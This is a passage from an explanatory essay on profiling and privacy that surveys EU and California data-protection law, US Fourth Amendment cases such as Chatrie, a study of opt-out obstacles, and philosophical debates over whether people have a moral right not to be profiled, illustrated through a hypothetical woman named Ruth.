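A more recent ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), narrowed the law's reach. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from its shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such comments are personal data for the Board, which can link the codes to names, but not necessarily for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the writers. The Board still had to tell people in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments. A company that buys location records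 without names could therefore argue that it has no obligations under the law to the people in them. This argument should often fail, because four places and times are enough to single out most phone users, but someone would have to challenge it in court.

### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar idea into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the proposal would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under that change, information would not have been personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

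The EU's definition of personal data has not changed. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing wording, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data protection supervisor had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, but the governments appeared to have dropped that idea by the spring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

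Another part of the governments' position could weaken the right to object. noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, reported in October 2026 that a new article would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". The article mentions the right to object, but noyb says that right would apply anyway. White describes the change more mildly, as clarifying the legal grounds for AI training, with safeguards. If noyb's reading is correct, a company could start using Ruth's data without first having to show that its interest outweighs hers, and she would have to find out about the company and object.

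### Biometric practices the AI Act bans

Objecting is unnecessary where the law forbids a practice outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of faces and other biometric data:

- building or enlarging face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, trade union membership, religion, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
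- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- live biometric identification by police in public places, except to find victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes

The second ban doesn't cover age, sex or health, and it doesn't cover political views inferred from someone's purchases or friends. The fourth doesn't stop police from searching recorded footage, which is how they would probably look for Ruth. It also doesn't apply to shops, but the GDPR's rules on sensitive data do. In 2021 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona paid a fine of about 2.5 million euros for scanning customers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its stores.

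Enforcement is harder against a company abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face search company, 30.5 million euros for building an illegal database. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unlawful.

### California's deletion platform and browser signals

California lets businesses collect and sell personal information until the person tells them to stop. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Somebody's Watching You* (2026), residents can ask a large business what it holds about them, have it delete what it collected from them, stop it from selling their data and limit its use of sensitive data. The committee says it is "virtually impossible" to work out which companies to ask.

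The state's Delete Act of 2023 addresses this problem for data brokers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website called DROP to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers. Since 1 August, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days, delete the person's data (including inferences), and keep deleting what they acquire later. This is much easier than writing to hundreds of companies, but brokers may keep information from public records, and the request doesn't reach companies that Ruth deals with directly or brokers that haven't registered. Researchers counted 543 registered brokers in 2025, whereas the committee cites an estimate of more than 4,000 in business.

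California's legal definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can demand to see these inferences even if the business drew them from public records. But the ordinary right to deletion covers only information collected from the person, so a consumer might be able to see an inference about her without being able to have it deleted.

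From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software in place of human judgement for certain important decisions will have to tell people beforehand, explain how the software works and usually let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to change the decision. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or advertising.

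A browser signal can make some of these requests automatically. Kraczon and Sherman (2026) report in *Good Luck Opting Out* that 21 American states have passed privacy laws with opt-out rights, and that 12 of them require companies to honour such signals. The best known, Global Privacy Control, sends each website a request not to sell or share the visitor's data. Ruth would have to switch it on only once, but it doesn't stop a website from profiling her for its own use. From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

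### How opt-outs perform

Kraczon and Sherman, who work with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, tested how easily people could use their right to opt out of the sale of their personal data. They chose 38 companies whose data could endanger people's privacy or safety: 15 data brokers, nine large technology companies, six surveillance suppliers, four social networks and four dating apps. Each researcher separately visited every company's website in a clean browser session, looked for a way to opt out and followed it until just before the final click. They then compared their results.

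| Obstacle | Companies |
|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading language | more than 20 |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | at least 17 |
| No clear link from the homepage | at least 15 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | at least 15 |
| No clear statement of what the opt-out leaves out | at least 14 |
| Login or payment required first | at least 11 |
| A privacy form without an option to stop sales | 6 |
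| Boxes or switches preset to allow sales | 4 |

The worst obstacles were at companies that sell reports on named people. Spokeo requires a separate request for each listing about a person and warns that the information may reappear. Whitepages also asks for the web address of each listing, but some of its full reports are behind a paywall, so people may have to buy a subscription before they can ask the company to stop selling their details. Delay can be dangerous. The man accused of murdering the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in 2025 had allegedly used such sites to research his targets.

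The AI companies did poorly too. OpenAI's form let people ask for personal information to be removed from ChatGPT's answers, but gave them no option to stop the company from selling or transferring it. The form also didn't explain that OpenAI might keep data it had already scraped for training. Anthropic had no opt-out form and told people to change their settings, reject cookies and switch on Global Privacy Control. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, gave an email address for Californians and no instructions for people in other states.

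Several location brokers asked for the phone's advertising identifier, which EFF advises people to disable. Someone who has disabled it may no longer be able to tell the broker which old records are hers.

The two reviewers picked the companies and judged what counted as confusing, so the counts don't describe companies in general. More importantly, they never submitted a form, so their study can't show whether a successful request stops the sales. Other evidence is mixed. Consumer Reports found in *Data Defense* (2024) that manual requests removed 70% of volunteers' listings from people-search sites within a week, while the paid removal services it tested removed only 35% in four months. In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), van Kempen and colleagues asked all 543 of California's registered brokers what they held about a person. More than 40% never replied. Some that replied asked for personal details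 they had not held before, to verify identity.

Companies have also ignored opt-outs that looked successful. The health website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million in 2025 after the state found that the site was still sending advertisers data about visitors who had opted out. The data included titles of articles for people with a new diagnosis, so an advertiser could guess that the reader was ill. Visitors would have noticed only if they had inspected the site's network traffic.

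### Phone records and the American police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search. For decades, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court applied this rule, called the third-party doctrine, to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979.

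The third-party doctrine generally lets US police obtain, without a warrant, information that people have given to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to a phone company's records of which masts a phone had used. Police had obtained at least a week of these records without a warrant. The court reasoned that they reveal far more than cheques, which the doctrine covers, and that people can hardly avoid producing them because a phone is indispensable to modern life.

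The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on every phone near a given place at a given time. Google first supplied an hour of location records, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building. Police picked nine of them, received two hours of location records for each, and then obtained the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

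The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data didn't count as a search. It also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share the data, since Google's Location History was optional and only about a third of account holders had switched it on. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against the government 6–3. Even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. And although the feature was optional, Google had repeatedly urged people to switch it on without telling them how often it would record their position. The court held that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", so in this setting failing to opt out doesn't amount to consent.

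The ruling doesn't ban geofence warrants. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this one was specific enough and had sufficient grounds. A change Google made in July 2025 may protect its users more than the ruling does. The company now keeps Location History on people's own phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

The protection also leaves out much of what could expose Ruth. The old rule still covers her bank records, and *Chatrie* did not overturn a 1983 decision that let police follow a car on public roads with a simple radio beeper. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally can't expect privacy in their Google searches, according to Fallon (2026). *Chatrie* also did not concern data that an agency buys from a broker. American police therefore need a warrant for the phone records Ruth avoids creating when she leaves her phone at home, but they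 can still get bank records, which she avoids by paying in cash, without one.

### What Ruth could refuse

Whether these laws help Ruth depends on the inference and on who draws it.

| Inference and observer | In the EU | In California | How she might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sleeps badly (insurer) | Probably needs her explicit consent or a legal exception | The new rules on automated decisions omit insurance | A request to see her data |
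| She is pregnant (shop's marketing department) | Has to stop if she objects | She can stop sales of the data, but not the shop's own profiling | Adverts for prams |
| She was here last month (shop with face recognition) | Usually needs her explicit consent | She can limit the use of her face data, except for security | A sign at the door |
| She was near a crime (police) | No general right to object | Police usually need a warrant for her phone's location | Probably only if they question or charge her |
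| She wrote the forum posts (former partner) | Probably no right under the GDPR if he keeps it to himself | No right, because the privacy law covers businesses | Perhaps never |

Under the GDPR, Ruth can ask what the insurer has inferred about her and, if software alone set her premium, how it used her data. If the insurer has treated her as a bad sleeper without her consent, she can probably make it stop. She can't object to the rule behind the inference, because it was drawn from 40 nurses who used a sleep app and doesn't identify anyone. She can also have the mistake corrected, but she would have to tell the insurer how she really sleeps. Some scholars have proposed a separate right to reasonable inferences, which would let people challenge the inference itself.

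### Individuals, state agencies and unknown observers

The GDPR doesn't apply to "purely personal or household" activities. The Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly, so it doesn't cover someone who publishes other people's details on an open website or a householder whose camera films the street. Ruth's former partner probably breaks data protection law if he posts a dossier on her. But if he runs an agent on his own computer and tells nobody, he can claim the exception, and she is unlikely to find out. Laws against stalking and harassment may apply once he follows or contacts her, but she needs protection before then. Until that point, her rights are more useful against the companies that might sell him her address.

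European police work under a separate directive that contains no right to object. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously harm people, unless a law authorises them. Officers can refuse to say whether they hold data on someone if answering would endanger an investigation, but that person can ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. In the Virginia robbery case, the police learned of innocent people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The defendant, Chatrie, could challenge the search because he was on trial. The procedure the Supreme Court describes includes no step for notifying the innocent people.

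Intelligence agencies have even more freedom, because national security falls outside EU law. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that British agencies appear to use AI, almost entirely in secret, to map relationships and to track and predict people's movements. It also found that the government exempts them from many of its rules. Privacy International had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so it can't tell how often the agencies do this or to whom.

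Ruth may not know which companies hold her data. The GDPR requires organisations that obtain someone's data from elsewhere to tell the person, normally within a month, but it excuses those for whom this would take disproportionate effort. If she knows of one company that has her data, she can usually demand the names of the organisations that received it, as the Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service. She could then ask each of them the same question, until one doesn't reply or maintains that its data aren't personal.

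Even if Ruth finds the right company, its records may not include her name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that can't tell which records are hers doesn't have to show them to her or delete them unless she provides enough information to find them. If a shop has tracked her for months as an unnamed woman in a mask, she might have to give it a photograph of herself and the dates of her visits to find out what data it holds about her.

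## Whether there is a moral right not to be profiled

If Ruth's former partner runs an AI agent on his own computer to find out about her and tells nobody, he may not be breaking any data protection law. She may still think he has wronged her. Whether he has depends partly on what a right not to be profiled is, which could be any of three things.

A moral right not to be profiled could be a liberty to hide, which means only that a person does nothing wrong by wearing a mask or posting under a pseudonym. Others would have no duty to refrain from identifying them. It could also be a claim against inference, which would give others a duty not to work out what the person has kept private. Or it could be a claim that others not act on what they infer. An insurer would then be allowed to infer that a customer sleeps badly, but not to charge them more for it.

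Better recognition software makes Ruth's liberty to hide less useful, since she is still free to wear a mask but cameras can see past it. The software doesn't weaken any claims she may have on other people, because those never depended on her being able to enforce them herself. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, compare someone who naively exposes a secret to a driver who carelessly leaves the keys in the car but still owns it. The comparison helps Ruth only if she has a claim to privacy in the first place.

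### Control over how one appears

Most people show different sides of themselves to different people. Ruth might tell her sister that she is pregnant months before she tells her manager. The philosopher Andrei Marmor, whose account Rumbold and Wilson adopt, bases the right to privacy on an interest in reasonable control over how one presents oneself to others. If this interest is important enough to give other people duties, then profiling that reveals to the manager what Ruth had told only her sister can breach a duty to her, because it takes away some of that control.

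The difficulty is in the word "reasonable". Nobody can fully control what others think of them, and Marmor accepts that nobody should have too much control over it either. Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character. Ruth can withhold the fact that she lost a job, but other people may judge whether she is wise or modest. The argument therefore protects some facts from some observers, and Marmor admits that the test for which ones is rough and vague.

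A related argument is that profiling reduces autonomy. People who expect companies to profile them may avoid certain clinics, books or friends, so profiling can narrow their choices even if nobody acts on the results. The argument is weaker for secret profiles. If Ruth's former partner secretly compiles a dossier about her and never uses it, she chooses as freely as before. On Marmor's account, he might still wrong her, because she has lost control over what he knows even if she never finds out.

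### Inferring secrets from public facts

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up received an alert when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. The app didn't tell the people whose posts it scanned. Samaritans argued that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public, but many users disagreed, and the charity withdrew Radar nine days after the launch.

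Rumbold and Wilson argue that such an app can violate the right to privacy even if it reads nothing private:

1. A person who has a privacy claim over a fact keeps it unless she waives it.
2. People can only waive a claim on purpose. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had argued in 1975 that someone who absent-mindedly leaves a private picture on view has waived her right that others not look at it.
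3. People who publish one fact often don't intend to publish what others can infer from it, and may not know that anyone could.
4. They therefore keep their claim over the inferred fact. Anyone who has reason to think they want it private has a duty not to work it out or pass it on.

Their main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA sequence online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. A geneticist discovers from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. On their account, he violates her right because she meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

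On this account, Ruth's precautions also matter to some extent even when they fail. Rumbold and Wilson advise observers to look at a person's wider conduct for clues to what she meant to make public. A mask that no longer prevents the shop's camera from identifying her is still good evidence that she doesn't want the shop to recognise her.

An obvious objection to this right is that people draw conclusions about each other all the time. Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right just by making the effort. But they say the duty lapses when someone can't help drawing the conclusion, as when one mouthful of a friend's coq au vin disproves his claim to have trained as a chef. They also say an infringement can be justified, for example when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

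Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, thinks these concessions are not enough. He defends the opposite principle, that inferring anything from legitimately obtained information never violates anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Jones often bores his neighbour Tim by talking about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and learns that owners of that truck tend to vote Republican, which suggests that Jones does too. Jones wanted to keep his vote private, but Mainz can't see where Tim went wrong, since every step was legitimate. Mainz argues that if Rumbold and Wilson were right, a Tim who already knew the pattern and couldn't stop himself from applying it would have to put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentioned the truck.

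Persson and Savulescu go further in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* (2022). They argue that acquiring information is not an action, because it consists in something causing a change in one's mind. In their view, people can have rights against particular ways of getting information and particular uses of it, but not against others coming to know it.

This argument is convincing about the coq au vin but much less so about profiling, because running a program is an action. Someone has to choose the target, start the search and usually pay for it. Even on Persson and Savulescu's view, Ruth could have a claim against that activity, though she would have to explain what is wrong with it apart from the knowledge it produces.

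Mainz's principle does apply to computers, but much depends on what counts as obtaining information legitimately. He concedes that companies may have acquired much of their data illegitimately, and his principle doesn't excuse inferences from such data. Harmless steps can also add up to something harmful. For example, it is innocent to notice when a neighbour leaves for work, but not to write it down every day for a year. Mainz could reply that keeping such a log is an illegitimate way to obtain information, but then most of the disputed cases would depend on how "legitimately" is defined.

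Mainz also mentions a challenge from the philosopher Lauritz Munch, who sees no good reason to treat learning a secret with an X-ray device differently from learning the same secret by statistical inference. In response, he suggests that the difference lies in how the observer got the underlying information, but he leaves a full reply for another occasion.

In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) offers another answer to the objection about ordinary thought. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse for an illicit reason, such as their race or gender. Schneider proposes that knowledge or belief about a person can similarly violate their privacy if it rests on illicit reasons. Most everyday guesses would then not violate privacy, but observers would need to know which reasons are illicit.

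### Speech and the benefits of profiling

A duty not to infer could also restrict speech. A reporter who works out from property records and flight logs that a minister took a bribe has inferred something the minister wanted to hide. Rumbold and Wilson could say that the public interest overrides the minister's claim, but editors would then have to weigh such claims before every investigation, and some would drop stories. A claim against acting on inferences raises this problem much less often. For example, a rule that forbids employers to reject pregnant applicants does not limit what employers may think or publish.

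Profiling can also help the person profiled, or someone else. Radar might have prevented a suicide. Rumbold and Wilson see no privacy violation in using tweets to track seasonal flu, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms are fairly relaxed about others knowing. They think suicidal thoughts are different because most people would want to keep them private. They don't treat rights as absolute, so on their view a large enough benefit could still justify overriding that wish. But Samaritans could easily have invited people to enrol their own accounts and choose which friends to alert, so the benefit was a weak reason for not asking them.

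### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity doesn't start from secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and sees nothing wrong with sharing or gathering it as such. Applied to profiling, the argument runs as follows:

1. Social life consists of different contexts, such as healthcare, education and commerce, each with its own purposes and values.
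2. Each context has norms about information. A complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass, such as consent or confidentiality.
3. A flow violates privacy if it breaches a norm that serves the purposes of its context.
4. Profiling can create such a flow, for example by turning a record of groceries into a health report for an insurer.

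The theory doesn't imply a right not to be profiled. A doctor who infers diabetes from a patient's thirst and weight loss is doing what the patient came for. But the theory can explain why a practice may be wrong even if it uses only public facts. Defenders of street cameras say that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum replies that people on a street can normally see who is looking at them, and a camera removes that condition. Engelmann and Nissenbaum would likewise regulate AI inference according to who receives the information and in what role, as well as whether the original data were sensitive.

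In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis predicts that companies would benefit if courts adopted the theory of contextual integrity. New technologies have no settled norms, so a judge would have to compare them with an older practice, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries. A shop that predicts pregnancies could compare itself to an attentive shopkeeper, while a customer might compare it to someone who reads her post. Diamantis expects the side with more money and courtroom experience to win more of these arguments. This is a reason not to use the theory as a legal test, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong about morality. Diamantis also acknowledges that every rival theory may be worse.

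Nissenbaum identifies a different weakness, which is that norms cover only information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates seem to mean nothing until software interprets them, so the norms don't cover them, even though companies can infer meaningful facts from this data.

### Predictive privacy

In *Predictive Privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) holds that an observer violates a person's predictive privacy by using many other people's data to predict personal information about that person without their knowledge and against their will. Mühlhoff (2021) uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a statistic about a group to a prediction about one person. The insurer in the earlier example took this step when it judged Ruth's sleep by that of 40 other nurses.

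The case for predictive privacy rests on two premises. The first is that a prediction can expose or disadvantage Ruth as much as a disclosure would. The second is that nobody has authorised the prediction, because she was silent and the nurses could consent only for themselves. If exposing or disadvantaging someone in this way requires their permission, the insurer has wronged her. Mühlhoff's larger aim is to regulate "prediction power", the advantage platform companies have over the rest of society because they can make such predictions.

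Mainz objects that people constantly make inferences of this kind. If all of Ruth's friends support the same party, anyone who knows them will guess that she does too. If their guess violated her right, he argues, everyone would be violating everyone else's rights all the time. He thinks a platform may still act wrongly when it *uses* such guesses, for example to manipulate voters.

The prediction may also be false. If Ruth sleeps soundly, the insurer has discovered nothing about her, and it is hard to see what private fact she has lost. The lecture slides *Prädiktive Privatheit* contain a narrower definition, in which the prediction must concern sensitive information and affect the person's chances and wellbeing. This deals with both problems, since it excludes a harmless guess about her politics but covers a false prediction that raises her premium. But much of the wrong then lies in how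 the insurer uses the prediction, so the definition moves close to a claim against acting on inferences.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose something more modest. A company that wanted to draw certain risky inferences would first have to justify them by explaining:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
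- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person concerned could later challenge an unreasonable inference. The insurer's conclusion about Ruth would probably fail the last test, because its rule was based on so few people.

A duty to justify profiling differs from a right not to be profiled because a company that meets the duty can continue. Suppose Ruth's insurer improved its methods until it could reliably tell who slept badly. Ruth could no longer complain about accuracy and would have to argue that sleep is none of an insurer's business. A right not to be profiled would let her refuse even if the inference was accurate and relevant.

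A company also benefits from judging its own inferences reasonable, and a high accuracy score can make a weak inference look sound. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated idea to fit whatever data are easy to get. They ask whether a model that tells Democrats from Republicans by their faces with 72% accuracy should count as working, and note that nobody seems able to say how high the score must be. A regulator would therefore have to examine what the model measures as well as how often it is right. The right would also do little for someone who doesn't want an observer to know the truth about her, since better evidence makes an inference easier to defend.

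### Three ways to detect a pregnancy

Suppose Ruth is pregnant and has told only her sister. A neighbour notices that she has stopped drinking wine and guesses that she is pregnant. A shop's software infers this from her purchases. Someone else runs an AI agent that searches for signs of pregnancy in every woman in the city.

| Account | Neighbour | Shop | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbold and Wilson | Infringes her right if he pries or tells others | Infringes it if the shop has reason to think she wants privacy | Does the same to every woman who wants privacy |
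| Mainz | No violation | No violation if the shop obtained its data legitimately | No violation if the sources are legitimate |
| Nissenbaum | Acceptable unless he tells, say, her employer | Depends on who receives the prediction and why | Hard to fit into any accepted context |
| Mühlhoff | Probably outside the definition | Violation if she doesn't know and would object | Violation on a large scale, and a source of prediction power |
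| Wachter and Mittelstadt | Outside the proposal | Allowed if the shop can justify it | Very hard to justify |

The neighbour does little wrong on any of these accounts as long as he keeps his guess to himself. He could hardly avoid making it, and a duty to forget it would be absurd.

The shop chose to buy software that predicts pregnancies, so it can't say the inference was unavoidable. If it only sends Ruth advertisements for prams, the harm may be slight, unless someone else in her home sees them. If the shop also employs her, it could decline to renew her contract and give another reason, and she might never be able to prove that it had acted on the prediction. A claim against acting on inferences is therefore hard to enforce once the inference exists, which is a good reason to stop some observers from making the inference. For much the same reason, interviewers should not ask applicants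 whether they are pregnant. This argument applies to employers and insurers, who have power over Ruth, but not to a curious neighbour.

The agent differs from Ruth's neighbour in scale. Mainz holds that the number of people an observer makes inferences about makes no difference in principle, and in one respect he is right. If guessing one woman's pregnancy wrongs nobody, repeating the guess for 20,000 women doesn't make any single guess morally wrong. But the agent's owner now has a list. An employer could use it to screen applicants, and a government that prohibits abortion could use it to check which pregnancies ended without a birth. No neighbour could do either with a single guess. The women also can't see who holds the list or ask him to keep quiet, as Ruth could ask her neighbour. Scale matters morally because it creates this power over people, which a claim that covers one inference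 at a time leaves out.

Automation also multiplies mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 women are pregnant, and the agent correctly classifies 95% of those who are and 95% of those who aren't. Its list of pregnant women will include 950 who are pregnant and 950 who are not. The list reveals no secret about the women wrongly included, but an employer who trusts it may reject them too. A claim against acting on inferences covers all 1,900 women, while an account based on keeping true facts private covers only the 950 who are pregnant.

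A health service might want the same list to warn pregnant women about contaminated water. The warning would benefit them, but the service could warn everyone in the city without finding out who was pregnant.

### From failed self-protection to restraints on observers

Many writers on privacy argue that because nobody can opt out, observers must be restrained. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a comment on the article *Brokering Safety*, blames the law for giving individuals a task that the data broker industry has made impossible. That is a good answer to anyone who blames Ruth for her own exposure, but it doesn't yet show that anyone owes her protection.

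People can't opt out of many things that others are free to do. Ruth can't stop her neighbours from forming opinions about her cooking, but that doesn't mean they must stop. Arguing that observers must be restrained because nobody can opt out therefore requires a further premise, that people have a claim against the inference or its use strong enough to justify restricting speech and losing benefits. The arguments above support this premise best for harmful uses of an inference and for deliberate profiling by those with power over the people they profile. They support it least for conclusions that someone only draws in their own head.

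Given that premise, the conclusion doesn't depend on the failure of self-protection, though that failure is a reply to those who say restraint is unnecessary when people can protect themselves. A householder with a good lock has the same claim against burglars as one whose lock is broken, and if Ruth has a claim against her insurer, she would keep it even if her precautions worked perfectly. Advocates of restraint therefore don't need to prove that opting out is impossible, and people whose precautions still work have no reason to oppose restraint on that ground.
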